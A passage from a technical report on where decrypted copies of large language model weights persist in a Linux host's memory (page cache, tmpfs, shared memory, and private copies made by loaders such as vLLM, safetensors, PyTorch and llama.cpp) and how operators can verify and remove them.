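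llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on ordinary hardware, added direct I/O for loading on Linux in December 2025. JTischbein (2025), in *Async DirectIO model loading on Linux*, gives speed as the reason. On a DGX Spark, a small NVIDIA computer whose CPU and GPU share memory, loading a 120-billion-parameter model through memory mapping took about 110 seconds the first time and about 67 on later attempts, when the cache could help. Direct reads don't have that advantage on later loads, but they run consistently at the sequential speed of the disk. A faster first load is a convenient argument for a setting that also leaves less plaintext behind.

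With uncached buffered I/O, a newer compromise, the program reads through the page cache as usual, and the kernel drops the pages after use. Linux Kernel Journey's *Self‑Destructing Page Cache* reports that the phone maker vivo adapted the F2FS filesystem to support this for AI models. In the same article, Huawei engineer Huang Xiaojia says that weight data does not need to stay in the page cache after loading. GPUDirect Storage avoids host memory altogether by moving data directly from a drive to the GPU, if the hardware and encryption method allow it.

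### Why operators keep weights cached

Operators keep weights cached mainly to make the next start faster. This matters most on platforms that start and stop copies of a model as demand changes. *DeepServe* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such platform at Huawei Cloud. Its management software predicts which models will need more copies and loads their files into the page cache in advance. When demand rises, the software gives priority to machines that already have the right model in memory.

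Each of these machines has 1.5 TB of RAM, which Hu and colleagues consider enough for ten models of 70 billion parameters or a hundred of 7 billion. At 2 bytes per parameter, either set takes 1.4 TB and leaves only about 100 GB for everything else, so these counts are closer to a maximum than a normal load. They don't discuss encrypted weights, but if a platform of this kind decrypted its disks in the kernel, a single machine could hold plaintext copies of ten large models, including some it had never run. An assessor would then need to know which models the scheduler might have preloaded, as well as which ones the machine serves.

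DeepServe can also copy weights from the accelerators of a running server over fast links, without reading the file on the new machine. This is generally quicker than local loading, but it needs more specialised hardware and cannot start the first copy of a model, because no server is running that model yet.

The page cache is also simple to manage. The documentation for AWS Neuron, Amazon's software for its own AI chips, favors it over a shared memory region that the application manages, because several server processes can share one copy without extra work and nobody has to create or clean up the region. But without an explicit clean-up step, nobody may notice that the weights are still in memory.

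Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Model Loading in LLM Inference by Programmable Page Cache*, describe a system that lets users replace the kernel's caching policy without changing the application. Their policy for model loading uses templates of how a model reads its files to decide what to fetch and evict. In the developers' best results, it reduced loading time by 79 per cent compared with existing optimisations, and raised throughput by 36 per cent when the number of servers varied with demand. A policy like this could help confidentiality by evicting weights as soon as they reach the accelerator, or harm it by keeping them in memory for the next start. On a machine that uses one, the kernel's default eviction rules don't reliably predict how long weights stay in the cache.

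### What a cold start costs

If a model runs entirely from GPU memory, clearing the cache slows only the next start, when the server has to read the files from storage and, if the disk is encrypted, decrypt them again. How much this matters depends on the storage and on how often the server restarts.

Kabakibo and colleagues measured how the page cache affects start-up time on a server with four SSDs that could together read 25 GB per second. They started vLLM with ten models of up to 14 billion parameters, once with the files in the page cache and once after flushing it, and repeated each test five times. Only the loading step changed significantly. They write that loading from SSD "slows down by a factor of 0.5×", which could mean that it took either 1.5 times or twice as long. They also write that overall start-up time "improves" by 1.04 times, although starting from an SSD should be slower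 than starting from RAM.

The most plausible interpretation is that a start with a flushed cache took about 4 per cent longer. If the paper's figure of 7 to 10 per cent for loading's share of start-up time refers to warm starts, loading took about 1.4 to 1.6 times as long with a flushed cache. If it refers to flushed starts, loading took about 1.6 to 2.2 times as long. Both readings of the 0.5 figure are therefore possible, and the effect on the whole start is small in either case. For one of the smaller models, which took about 20 seconds to start from a warm cache, an extra 4 per cent is 0.8 seconds.

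The example model is five times the size of the largest model in that test, and many servers have slower drives. Reading its 140 GB takes at least 5.6 seconds at 25 GB per second, and about 47 seconds at 3 GB per second. Decryption may add to this if the CPU cannot keep up with the drives. For a server that restarts every few weeks, even a minute of loading is acceptable if it removes a full plaintext copy from memory. The delay would be harder to accept on a platform that starts new copies of the model many times an hour.

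Network storage can make cold starts far slower. In an example from NVIDIA's guide, Kimi-K2.7-Code, a 554 GiB model with about a trillion parameters, ran on 16 GPUs in two servers. Its files were on Lustre, a filesystem that spreads data over several storage volumes. Loading initially took 4,575 seconds (about 76 minutes), an effective speed of about 124 MB per second, although the storage could deliver 8 GB per second in total.

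The slow loading had two causes. The default loader made small reads largely one after another, so it spent much of its time waiting for the network. In a test that bypassed the cache, reading from one volume in 128 KiB blocks achieved about 228 MB per second, while 16 MiB blocks achieved about 1.6 GB per second. Each file was also stored on a single volume, so reading it could not use the combined speed of all four. NVIDIA switched to a loader that makes many large reads at once and spread each file over the four volumes. Loading then took 318 seconds, and NVIDIA attributes most of the improvement to the loader.

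The faster run followed a checksum pass over all the files, and NVIDIA does not say whether the servers' page caches were empty before it began, so some of the data may have come from memory. But the run averaged about 1.9 GB per second, which the storage could easily deliver without caching.

With the original configuration, losing the cached weights could mean more than an hour of downtime, so an operator would have had a strong reason to keep them. After the changes, losing them means about 5 minutes of downtime per restart. Operators should check whether the loader is using the storage properly before they use slow cold starts to justify a permanent plaintext cache.

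Decrypting in the application can keep most of the cache's speed benefit without leaving plaintext in the cache. The ciphertext can stay cached between starts, so the server doesn't have to read it from slow storage again, and decrypting the example model each time would add only seconds at Tensorizer's reported speed.

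## Decrypting weights into a filesystem held in memory

Decrypting weights inside the application requires a loader that supports it. If the serving program reads only unencrypted weight files, the operator can first run a separate step that fetches the encrypted files, obtains the key and writes decrypted copies to a filesystem held in memory. The serving program then opens those copies as ordinary files. On Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, the decryption step is often an init container, which has to finish before the main container starts.

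This arrangement needs no change to the server and can keep plaintext off the disk, but it puts all 140 GB of the example model in host memory as plaintext before loading begins. The files stay there until something removes them.

### How tmpfs stores files

The usual Linux filesystem for this purpose is tmpfs. According to *Tmpfs* in the Linux kernel documentation, tmpfs keeps its files in the page cache and creates none on the hard drive. Unmounting it destroys its contents.

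The kernel keeps tmpfs pages in the same cache as pages read from a disk, but has to treat them differently. *Ramfs, rootfs and initramfs* (Landley, 2005) explains why using ramfs, the simpler filesystem from which tmpfs developed. The kernel can discard clean pages from disk files, but a ramfs page has no copy in storage, so the kernel never marks it clean and cannot reclaim it. tmpfs adds support for swap, so when memory runs short, the kernel can free a tmpfs page's memory after writing the page to swap.

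For the same reason, posix_fadvise and drop_caches, which clear cached disk files, have no effect on weights in tmpfs. A clean-up script that relies on them will leave all 140 GB in place.

By default, a tmpfs filesystem can grow to half of the machine's RAM, or about 500 GB on the example host. On a 251 GB server the limit would be about 125 GB, so decryption would run out of space partway through the model. The administrator could raise the limit, but the documentation warns that a machine with oversized tmpfs filesystems will deadlock, because the kernel's out-of-memory handler cannot free their contents. The handler can kill the serving process, but the weight files remain in memory.

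Linux counts tmpfs files as shared memory, shown as "Shmem" in /proc/meminfo and "shared" in the output of the free command. These totals also include other kinds of shared memory, so the documentation recommends df and du for measuring tmpfs itself. After a deletion, df is the better check on whether the plaintext has gone, because it includes deleted files that a process still has open, while du counts only files that still have names.

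### ramfs, RAM disks and /dev/shm

ramfs has no size limit and never uses swap. This keeps plaintext off the swap device, but a faulty download could fill the whole of memory. Landley advises giving only root or a trusted user write access.

A RAM disk made with the kernel driver brd instead simulates a disk in memory, and the administrator creates an ordinary filesystem such as ext4 on it. Landley points out that reading from a RAM disk copies the data into the page cache, as with a real disk. The example model could therefore take up 280 GB, half on the simulated disk and half in the cache. The kernel can discard the cached half, but the other half stays in memory. Deleting a file may only mark its blocks as free, without clearing the memory that holds them. People often use "RAM disk" loosely to mean tmpfs, so an assessor should check which one a server uses.

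/dev/shm is a tmpfs filesystem that the standard C library uses for POSIX shared memory, which lets separate processes use the same region of memory. Weights in /dev/shm behave like weights in any other tmpfs. The kernel also has an internal tmpfs mount for older System V shared memory and for anonymous memory that processes share. If a loader puts weights there, they won't appear in any directory, but they still count towards Shmem.

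### Swapping and the noswap option

By default, tmpfs can use swap. Nothing needs to read the weight files again after the model has loaded, so when the kernel swaps out idle memory, it may well include their pages. This can write plaintext to a disk, which the operator chose tmpfs to avoid, and the plaintext may remain on the swap device after the files are gone.

The noswap mount option prevents the kernel from swapping tmpfs pages to disk. According to the Linux man-pages' *tmpfs(5)*, it has been available since Linux 6.4, and a remount must keep the original setting, so the operator has to set it when first mounting the filesystem. The Linux kernel change that introduced the option makes the filesystem's pages unevictable, like ramfs pages. On older kernels, the operator can use ramfs, turn off swap for the whole host or encrypt the swap device.

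With noswap, the kernel cannot reclaim the memory until the files are removed. That is acceptable on the example host but would be much riskier on a 251 GB server. Inside an ordinary virtual machine, the option controls only the guest's swap. The host may still swap out the virtual machine's memory, including pages that the guest would never swap out itself.

### Memory use during loading

In the running example, plaintext in tmpfs grows from nothing to 140 GB as the decryption step decrypts the 30 files. If the step first downloads the ciphertext to a disk, the page cache may also hold up to 140 GB of ciphertext, but the kernel can reclaim that space when it needs memory. Decrypting the data as it arrives avoids the disk copy.

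Total memory use then depends on how the server reads the files. If it maps them, its processes use the tmpfs pages directly, and the total stays at 140 GB. If it reads them into its heap, it creates a second copy. A loader that holds the entire model in the heap before transferring it brings the total to 280 GB.

Reading the files in pieces needs much less memory. *Speeding up Model Loading with fastsafetensors* (Yoshimura, Chiba and colleagues, 2025) describes a loader from IBM that can copy files from tmpfs to the GPU through buffers in host memory. Each reading thread has a 160 MB buffer, and the paper's tests used at most 16 threads per GPU. With 16 threads per GPU, four GPUs would need about 10 GB of buffers in addition to the 140 GB of files.

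The methods for bypassing the page cache do not help with tmpfs. GPUDirect Storage did not support tmpfs when Yoshimura and colleagues tested it. Direct I/O cannot avoid the page cache because tmpfs stores the file there.

### What releases the files

Transferring weights to a GPU copies their bytes but does not delete, close or unmap the source file. The 140 GB in tmpfs therefore remains unchanged after each of the four GPUs has received its 35 GB and the server is answering requests. A memory shortage is unlikely to remove it, and the GPU does not signal to the kernel that the files are no longer needed.

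Deleting a file, which Linux calls unlinking, removes its name from a directory. The file itself exists until the last process that has it open closes it, according to the Linux man-pages' *unlink(2)*. Closing the file may not free its contents, because a memory mapping of it still works afterward. For shared memory objects, which Linux stores in tmpfs, the kernel destroys the contents only after every process has unmapped them, according to *shm_open(3)*.

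The kernel keeps a deleted file's pages while any process still maps the file, because that process can still use them. If the kernel freed the pages on deletion, the process could read another program's data through its old mapping. So if one of the example's four serving processes still maps all 30 files, deleting them frees none of the 140 GB. The directory looks empty and du reports almost nothing, but df still shows the space in use.

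Truncating a file to zero length can release its memory even while a process still has the file mapped, because truncation also removes the pages from existing mappings. If that process then tries to read the missing data, the kernel sends it an error signal that normally kills it. Truncation is safe only if the server will never use its mapping again, and in that case a loader that unmaps the files properly is preferable.

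Unmounting the filesystem releases all its files at once, but only if none is in use. According to the Linux man-pages' *umount(2)*, a lazy unmount completes only when the filesystem stops being busy, so an administrator could run one, see the directory disappear and still have 140 GB of plaintext in memory.

On Kubernetes, the decrypted files usually go into a memory-backed emptyDir volume, a tmpfs filesystem belonging to a pod (a group of containers that run together). The volume remains after the init container finishes and even after the serving container crashes and restarts. Unless something deletes the files sooner, the plaintext stays there for as long as the pod exists, which can be weeks.

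### Deleting the files after loading

An operator who manages the filesystem directly can remove the plaintext in the following order:

1. Before decryption, mount a separate tmpfs with noswap, a size limit slightly above 140 GB, and permissions that admit only the decryption step and the server.
2. Start the server and wait until all four processes have finished loading. One process may report that it is ready while another is still reading.
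3. Check that no process has any of the 30 files open or mapped. The lsof command can show both.
4. Overwrite the files with zeros and then delete them. In tmpfs, overwriting changes the file's own memory, whereas deletion alone may leave the plaintext in freed pages. If the server still has the files mapped, it could read the zeros as weights, so this step has to come after the check.
5. Confirm with df that the space is free, then unmount the filesystem normally. A "busy" error means that a process is still using it.

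On Kubernetes, the operator would only delete the decrypted files and leave the unmounting to Kubernetes. The serving container often has read-only access to its model directory, so another container in the pod may have to delete them.

Deleting the names earlier, while processes still have the files open, guarantees that a crash won't leave a named file behind. The example program in the shm_open manual page does this with a shared memory object used by two processes, and the kernel frees the memory when both have finished. This suits a server whose processes have already opened every file they need, but model loaders often open weight files one after another, and deleting the names too early would make the later opens fail.

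Some loaders keep their mappings as long as the model runs, and layers that the server computes from host memory may still depend on them. In those cases, the operator can't complete step 3 without changing the loader or its settings.

### The cost at restart

After deletion, every restart must decrypt the weights again. Downloading the example's ciphertext over a 10-gigabit network connection takes nearly two minutes, although keeping it on a local disk avoids that delay. Decryption adds a few seconds at Tensorizer's reported speed. Because the server normally starts only after the whole model has been decrypted, these times add to the loading time instead of overlapping with it.

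A restart also needs the key again. If the key comes from a remote service, a fault in that service can keep the model offline, even though all the encrypted files are present.

When a serving container crashes, Kubernetes by default restarts it without running the init container again. The model directory is then empty, so the server fails, possibly repeatedly. The operator can avoid this by having the server's start-up script decrypt the weights if they are missing, or by replacing the whole pod after a crash.

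Keeping the decrypted files would avoid all of this, but the gain in loading speed can be modest. Yoshimura and colleagues compared loading from tmpfs with loading from four fast SSDs. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, gained the most from tmpfs, while larger models on several GPUs gained relatively little. The SSDs could together supply 28 GB per second, and each GPU's PCI Express connection was limited to 32 GB per second, which restricted how much faster loading from memory could be. A server with slower storage would benefit more from tmpfs. Their files were unencrypted, so the comparison does not include decryption.

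### What published deployments do

Alibaba Cloud sells a version of this pattern for ACK, its Kubernetes service. The company's guide, *Securely Deploy vLLM Inference Services in ACK Heterogeneous Confidential Computing Clusters* (updated March 2026), uses a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, as its example. The customer encrypts the model with gocryptfs, a FUSE-based encrypted filesystem, and uploads it to cloud storage. When the pod starts, a separate service, Trustee, checks that the processor and GPU are running in their protected modes and then releases the key.

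Cachefs, a sidecar (a helper container that runs alongside the server), decrypts the model files and mounts them in the vLLM container at /tmp/model, where vLLM opens them as ordinary files. Alibaba Cloud does not specify whether this directory is a tmpfs, and having "/tmp" in its path does not make it one. gocryptfs normally decrypts data as programs read it. If Cachefs does the same, the plaintext is in the sidecar's buffers and in the page cache, where the kernel can reclaim it. If Cachefs instead decrypts the whole model in advance, a complete plaintext copy may be in tmpfs. An assessor can find out by checking the filesystem type at /tmp/model and the sidecar's memory use.

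The guide includes no step for deleting or unmounting the decrypted files after loading. At its final check, Cachefs should be running along with the server and three other sidecars, so the files apparently stay available for the life of the pod. A sidecar that decrypts on demand also has to keep the key. The pod runs in a confidential VM, which hides its memory from the hypervisor, but root inside the VM could still read the plaintext.

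In *Confidential Inferencing*, an experimental Red Hat project, an init container copies the model image from a registry into a "ramdisk" inside a confidential container. The three-step instructions end with starting the inference pod and don't include deleting the copy.

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes another approach, which puts the model in an encrypted container image. The model's owner verifies the protected environment before releasing the key that decrypts the image. Deleting the model file from the running container may not remove the decrypted weights, because containers commonly use a layered filesystem in which deleting a file that came with the image only hides it from the container. The decrypted original remains in the layer below, which may itself be in memory.

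Phala supplies a tool that obtains the key for AWS Nitro enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines, and lets the operator decide how to use it. Phala's documentation lists encrypting a RAM disk as a common choice. This protects the RAM disk's contents, but reading files through the encryption layer still puts plaintext in the page cache. The tool can also deliver the key as a file or through shared memory, which leaves the operator another copy of the key to erase.

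Tinfoil, which hosts models in confidential VMs, limits which containers can access the decrypted files. By default, every container can access an unencrypted model, but the operator has to assign an encrypted one to specific containers. This reduces the number of programs that could read the files or keep them open after deletion.

### Shared memory compared with the page cache

A loader can also put the weights in shared memory without a separate decryption step. AWS's *Checkpoint Loading Framework Capability* compares this with relying on the page cache when several processes load a model onto Amazon's Neuron chips. With shared memory, each process copies part of the model into a common region and then takes the pieces it needs from that region, whereas with the page cache, each process reads its pieces directly from the safetensors files.

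Loading through the page cache was somewhat faster than loading through shared memory. Llama 3 405B, a model of about 750 GB, took 85 seconds to load on one server with an empty page cache and 100 seconds with shared memory. On a second run, the times were 61 and 75 seconds. For the smaller GPT-OSS 120B, they were 12 and 14 seconds. Each serving program on the machine also needs enough shared memory to hold the full model.

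Shared memory works with any weight format and lets the loader transform whole tensors before dividing them among the chips. The page-cache method needs a format, such as safetensors, that lets a program read part of a tensor.

Having to clean up shared memory explicitly can be an advantage for confidentiality, although AWS counts it as a drawback, because the application can erase the region as soon as loading finishes. An extra 15 seconds matters little on a server that runs for weeks.

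However, AWS's shared-memory method also reads the files through the page cache. If the disk or kernel decrypts them, the example host could hold 140 GB of plaintext in the cache and another 140 GB in shared memory. Cleaning up the shared region would remove only the second copy. Shared memory makes more sense when the application decrypts the files itself. The cache then holds ciphertext, and all four processes can share one plaintext copy, which the application erases after loading.

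## Memory-mapped safetensors and loaders that make private copies

Once the serving program can open plaintext weight files, either on an unlocked disk or in tmpfs, the loader determines how much more plaintext ends up in anonymous memory. On the example server, each of the four worker processes (one per GPU) may make its own private copies.

### How mapping works

A program maps a file with the mmap system call. When a worker maps one of the example's 4.7 GB files, the kernel reserves a range of virtual addresses of the same length and records which file it belongs to. The kernel doesn't need to read any weights yet, so the call can finish almost immediately.

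The kernel reads the file's data when the program first uses an address in the range. The process's page table has no entry for that address yet, so the processor raises a page fault, which interrupts the program and runs the kernel. The kernel looks for the page in the page cache and, if it isn't there, reads it from storage into the cache. It then enters the cached page's physical address in the process's page table and lets the program continue. It usually adds entries for neighbouring cached pages at the same time, so reading the file's 1.15 million pages causes far fewer than 1.15 million faults.

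From then on, the process reads the cached page directly, so mapping adds no second physical copy, even when all four workers map the same file.

### Why a fall in resident memory proves little

A mapping ends when the program unmaps the file or exits. The kernel then removes the page table entries, but the cached pages stay in memory, possibly for weeks.

This makes the usual memory figures for a process misleading, because they can fall without the weights being erased. Tools such as top report a process's resident set size (RSS), the amount of physical memory that its page tables point to. When a worker unmaps a 4.7 GB file that it has read completely, its RSS falls by 4.7 GB, but fincore still shows the whole file in the page cache. RSS also falls when the kernel swaps out anonymous memory, which writes any plaintext there to disk, and when a program returns a heap buffer to the kernel,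 which may leave the contents in free memory.

Adding up RSS can also overstate the number of copies. If the four workers each mapped and read all 30 files and kept them mapped, their combined RSS would include 560 GB of weights, although RAM held only one 140 GB copy.

For each process, /proc/PID/status divides RSS into RssFile (pages from mapped files), RssAnon (anonymous memory) and RssShmem (shared memory, including tmpfs files). /proc/PID/smaps lists each mapping separately. Its "Private_Clean" figure counts unmodified pages that only one process currently has mapped. For a weight file, these are still ordinary page cache pages, not private copies. The "Anonymous" figure shows how much of a mapping the kernel has replaced with separate copies.

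### One tensor's path through the safetensors library

A weight matrix with 28,672 rows and 8,192 columns, a realistic size for a 70-billion-parameter model, occupies 470 MB at 2 bytes per number. Each worker needs a quarter of the rows, or 117 MB.

1. The worker calls safe_open, the library's function for opening a file. The library reads the header, and PyTorch maps the file as a storage object, its term for the block of memory behind one or more tensors.
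2. The worker calls get_tensor with the matrix's name. The library looks up its position and returns a tensor that points into the mapping. This tensor has a shape and a number type, but the process has not yet touched its 470 MB of data.
3. The worker narrows the tensor to its own quarter of the rows. These rows are consecutive in the file, so the result is another pointer into the mapping.
4. The worker copies this quarter into GPU memory. Reading it causes the page faults, and the data passes through a staging buffer on the way.
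5. The worker drops its references to the tensor and moves on to the next one.

PyTorch's own format used to require an extra copy on the CPU at this stage. According to the safetensors README on Docs.rs, the library avoids that copy by letting PyTorch open the file directly as storage.

The storage object keeps the file mapped, and every CPU tensor taken from the file holds a direct or indirect reference to that object. Closing the file returned by safe_open removes only one reference, and PyTorch unmaps the file when the last one is gone. If a program keeps a single 16 KB tensor on the CPU, for example in a list for later processing, the whole 4.7 GB file stays mapped, and posix_fadvise cannot clear the pages that the process has touched. The program can avoid this by cloning the tensor into a private copy and dropping the original.

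Moving a tensor to the GPU produces a new tensor with no connection to the file. Hugging Face's *Safetensors* shows how a program can name a GPU when it opens the file, so that get_tensor returns a tensor on that device. The same guide shows get_slice, which selects part of a tensor before the library loads it. Both make it easier to avoid keeping CPU tensors longer than necessary, but the pages the program reads still go into the page cache.

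The library can also work without mapping. Hugging Face's documentation for the NumPy interface lists two backends: "mmap", the default, and "pread", which fetches the tensor's bytes with an ordinary read call. With "pread", the process holds a private copy of each tensor in addition to the cached one.

### vLLM's loading strategies

vLLM has several strategies for loading safetensors files, which the operator selects with a setting named safetensors_load_strategy. The following figures assume that the drive or the kernel decrypts the files, so that the page cache holds plaintext, and that the host has enough free memory to keep it all. If the files are in tmpfs, the 140 GB of cached pages are the tmpfs files themselves.

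According to its source code, vLLM by default maps one file at a time and takes the tensors in it one by one, as in the example above. Each worker goes through all 30 files and copies only its own share to its GPU. A worker's file-backed memory therefore rises and falls as it moves between files, and never needs to exceed about 4.7 GB. The page cache, however, grows to 140 GB and stays there after the last file is closed. An assessor who watched only the workers' RSS would see a small, temporary peak and miss the cached weights.

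The default also includes the automatic prefetching for network filesystems, which runs only if the model fits within 90 per cent of available RAM. The example model therefore needs at least 156 GB available, and a busy 251 GB server might have less. vLLM would then skip the prefetching but still map and read every file, leaving the most recently read part of the model in the cache.

The "lazy" strategy maps files in the same way without automatic prefetching. On local storage, it leaves the same plaintext as the default.

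The "prefetch" strategy reads the files into the cache on any kind of storage. vLLM divides the files among the workers, so with 30 files and four workers, each worker prefetches seven or eight. Their threads read each file in blocks and discard the data, but the pages stay in the cache. If an operator requests prefetching for a model that exceeds the 90 per cent limit, vLLM logs a warning that memory may run out and prefetches anyway.

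Prefetching runs in the background during loading, so a slow thread could put weights back into the cache after an operator has cleared it. Each worker logs a message when it finishes prefetching, and a clean-up script should wait for all four messages before clearing the cache.

The "eager" strategy reads an entire file into ordinary process memory before using any of it. vLLM recommends this for network filesystems, where mapping can cause many small, scattered reads, but warns that it uses more CPU memory. The setting's description could suggest that each worker loads the whole model at once. In the source code, each worker reads one file at a time, but several copies overlap:

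- The worker reads the new file into one 4.7 GB block.
- The safetensors function that interprets this block has traditionally copied each tensor into memory of its own, which adds another 4.7 GB until the worker releases the block.
- The previous file's tensors remain in memory until the new ones are ready, which adds a further 4.7 GB.

One worker can therefore hold about 14 GB of private plaintext, and four can hold about 56 GB if they all peak at once. A version of safetensors that avoided its copy would reduce that total to about 37 GB. Eager loading uses buffered reads, so the page cache holds another 140 GB. Each worker reads every file in full, though it needs only a quarter of the data. After loading, the private buffers become free memory, but the cached copy stays in the page cache.

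The number of files matters much more for eager loading than for mapping. If the example model came as a single 140 GB file, each worker would first have to read all of it into memory. Four workers would need at least 560 GB, and twice that if safetensors copied the tensors, which is more than the host has.

A mixture-of-experts model contains sub-networks called experts, only some of which process each piece of text, and an operator can assign different experts to different GPUs. When vLLM maps the files, a worker can avoid reading other workers' experts from storage. With eager loading, it reads the entire file and then discards those experts. The difference matters most when a model runs on several hosts, because skipping experts can keep part of the model out of each host's memory. On a single host, the workers together need all the experts, so the cache can still hold the whole model.

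vLLM also offers a way to restart quickly without relying on cached files. Its "ipc_cache" format uses a separate process that keeps the weights ready after any quantization (conversion to a smaller number format), and the server obtains them through CUDA IPC, which lets processes share GPU memory. If that process keeps running, an operator should be able to clear the page cache and still restart the server without reading the model from disk.

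### Pickle checkpoints and formats that create more files

Some older models come only as pickle-based files, which PyTorch writes with torch.save and reads with torch.load. vLLM falls back to these if there are no safetensors files. By default, torch.load reads the data into private memory instead of mapping it, so host memory holds the cached file and a separate copy for each worker.

vLLM normally loads pickle files one at a time and drops each file's tensors before opening the next. If the example model came as 30 pickle files, this would take about 4.7 GB per worker, or 19 GB for all four. That is less than eager loading uses for safetensors files.

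The multi-threaded version of the pickle loader can use far more memory. It starts a loading task for every file and keeps all the tasks in a list. Python stores each task's result with the task, so deleting the loader's reference to a file's tensors doesn't release them. According to this reading of the source code, each worker could gradually build up all 140 GB in private memory and release it only when the function ends. With four workers and the page cache, the example host could hold 700 GB of plaintext. The safetensors version doesn't keep such a list. According to a comment in its code, storing all the loaded files at once can exhaust memory.

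The table shows the example model's plaintext under each method.

| vLLM loading method | Page cache | Private memory at peak, four workers | After loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default or lazy | 140 GB | Temporary copies of individual tensors, if any | 140 GB in the page cache |
| Prefetch | 140 GB, usually filled sooner | Same, plus small read buffers | Same |
| Eager | 140 GB | About 37 to 56 GB | Same, plus whatever survives in freed buffers |
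| Pickle, one file at a time | 140 GB | About 19 GB | Same as eager |
| Pickle, multi-threaded | 140 GB | Up to 560 GB | Same as eager |

Another option, "npcache", loads a pickle checkpoint once, writes each tensor to a separate NumPy file in a folder named "np" inside the model directory, and uses those files for later loads. The folder holds a second complete set of unencrypted weights unless the filesystem encrypts it. On tmpfs, it takes up another 140 GB of host memory. A script that deletes only the original 30 files would leave the folder in place.

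A program that uses PyTorch directly, without a serving framework, can hold two private copies of the weights. In the usual sequence, as Sebastian Raschka describes it, torch.load creates one set of tensors in CPU memory, constructing the model allocates another, and load_state_dict copies the values from the first to the second. Loading a 140 GB checkpoint in one piece this way takes 280 GB of private memory, plus the cached file.

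Raschka explains three changes that together avoid this. Passing mmap=True to torch.load makes the first set point into the file. Constructing the model on PyTorch's "meta" device records the shapes of its tensors without allocating memory for their values. Passing assign=True to load_state_dict then puts the mapped tensors into the model without copying them. Mapping alone would still leave a private 140 GB copy in the model's own tensors. With all three changes, the only full copy on the host is in the page cache, but the mapping stays open until the program moves the model to the GPU or deletes it.

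### What turns mapped weights into private copies

Even a loader that maps its files can create private copies if it changes the weights before sending them to the GPU.

The simplest case is writing to a mapped tensor. When PyTorch maps a checkpoint with torch.load, the mapping is private by default, meaning that changes don't reach the file or other processes. The process shares the cached pages until it writes to one. The kernel then copies that page into anonymous memory and directs the process to the copy, which is called copy-on-write. Changing one number copies a whole 4 KiB page. Multiplying every weight by a constant in place would copy the entire mapped model into anonymous memory and leave the original values in the page cache. If all four workers changed the same tensor, each would have its own changed copy.

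Converting weights to another number format needs new memory because the converted bytes differ from those in the file. Converting the 470 MB matrix from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers on the CPU would create a private copy of 940 MB. Even without an explicit conversion step, an ordinary blocking copy in PyTorch converts the data on the CPU first if the file and the model on the GPU use different formats. This saves GPU memory but puts another plaintext copy in host memory.

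Quantization on the CPU has a similar effect but produces less data. Reducing the example model from 16 to 4 bits per weight would produce about 35 GB of new data, plus some scaling factors. The quantized weights are slightly less precise but still make up a usable model, so an assessor should count them as plaintext. A loader that quantizes the whole model before sending it to the GPU has to hold all 35 GB at once, while one that sends each tensor as soon as it is quantized does not.

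Dividing a tensor among GPUs can create a copy, depending on how the tensor is split. In the earlier example, each worker took consecutive rows, which it could send straight from the mapping. Some layers instead divide the matrix by columns. Each worker then needs a short piece of every row, and PyTorch generally collects these pieces into a temporary buffer before the transfer. For the 470 MB matrix, the buffers would take 117 MB per worker, or 470 MB for all four.

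Loader code can also copy tensors explicitly. vLLM's loader for the Run:ai Model Streamer, a library that reads many parts of a model at once, clones every tensor it receives from the library. If the streamer delivers tensors to CPU memory, each one briefly has a second private copy there.

Processing the weights after they reach the GPU avoids these host copies. vLLM has a helper function that applies a final transformation to the model's parameters after loading, and if those parameters are on the GPU, the new values are too. An operator who needs quantized weights can also quantize them once in advance and encrypt the result, so the server never has to create a second version.

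### How llama.cpp uses its mapping

llama.cpp reads model files in its own format, GGUF, and can run some of a model's layers on the CPU and others on a GPU. For layers that run on the CPU, its tensors can point directly into the mapped file, and the processor computes from the page cache. The mapping then has to stay open for as long as the model runs.

Memory mapping works only if the file stores weights in the layout the program needs at run time. Justine (2023) recounts adding memory mapping to llama.cpp, whose original loader filled several data structures as it read a model. To map the weights, the developers would need a new file with the same memory layout the program used at run time.

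For layers assigned to a GPU, llama.cpp copies the data from the mapping to the device. After loading everything, it calls `unmap_fragment`, declared in the `llama-mmap` header, to unmap the parts of each file before the first and after the last tensor that still depends on the mapping. Everything between those two tensors stays mapped, including any data already copied to the GPU.

Suppose the example model is a single GGUF file with 80 layers in order, the first 20 on the CPU and the other 60 on GPUs. llama.cpp would keep roughly the first 35 GB mapped and unmap the remaining 105 GB. But if an operator keeps part of every layer on the CPU, as people often do with the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, the CPU tensors are spread throughout the file, so almost the whole file stays mapped, including weights already on a GPU.

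llama.cpp keeps the input embedding, the table that converts each token into numbers, in host memory throughout serving, even when every layer is on a GPU. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 8,192 two-byte numbers for each, this table takes about 2.1 GB, a small part of the model.

Lin (2026), in *fix*, a patch for the Python interface to llama.cpp, reports that the entire file stays mapped until the process exits, even after all the weights have gone to the GPU. This conflicts with the unmapping step in llama.cpp's own code, so an assessor should check /proc/PID/maps, which lists the parts of the file that are still mapped. Lin's patch turns mapping off when all the weights are going to the GPU, so they pass through a temporary buffer instead. That may reduce the memory attributed to the process, but ordinary reads leave the same 140 GB in the page cache.

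### Repacking and the load modes

llama.cpp can also rearrange weights for faster computation on the CPU, which it calls repacking. Debian's *llama-server*, the manual page for llama.cpp's server program, lists this as enabled by default. Repacked weights no longer match the file, so they need private memory, and the host can hold both versions. Repacking may not happen on every machine. The manual describes a separate option, --no-host, that bypasses one type of buffer so that llama.cpp can use "extra buffers", and repacked weights go into buffers of this kind.

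A measurement of llama.cpp's memory use is consistent with two copies of the weights. *MemVanta* (Singla, Singla and colleagues, 2026) compared llama.cpp with the paper's own low-memory program, running a 7-billion-parameter model on the CPU only. The model's Q4_0 format takes about 4.5 bits per weight, so the weights should occupy about 3.5 GiB. llama.cpp's RSS peaked at 7.24 GiB, roughly twice that. The other program peaked at 3.80 GiB with the same file, but generated text about five times more slowly.

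In a second test, with a shorter workload, Singla and colleagues limited the memory available to each program and disabled swap. llama.cpp failed at 3,584 MiB but ran at 3,840 MiB, slightly more than one copy of the weights. This would make sense if about half of its peak memory use was mapped file pages, which the kernel could discard under pressure, and the other half was repacked weights, which it couldn't. Singla and colleagues did not measure these parts separately, and they list temporary buffers and other working data as possible contributors, so repacking is a likely but unproven explanation.

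llama.cpp's load modes change where the CPU copy is and whether the kernel can reclaim it. Mozilla.ai's *CLI Arguments and Flags*, part of the documentation for a packaged version of llama.cpp called llamafile, explains that a single option, --load-mode, has replaced the older flags for mapping, locking and direct I/O. The main modes work as follows:

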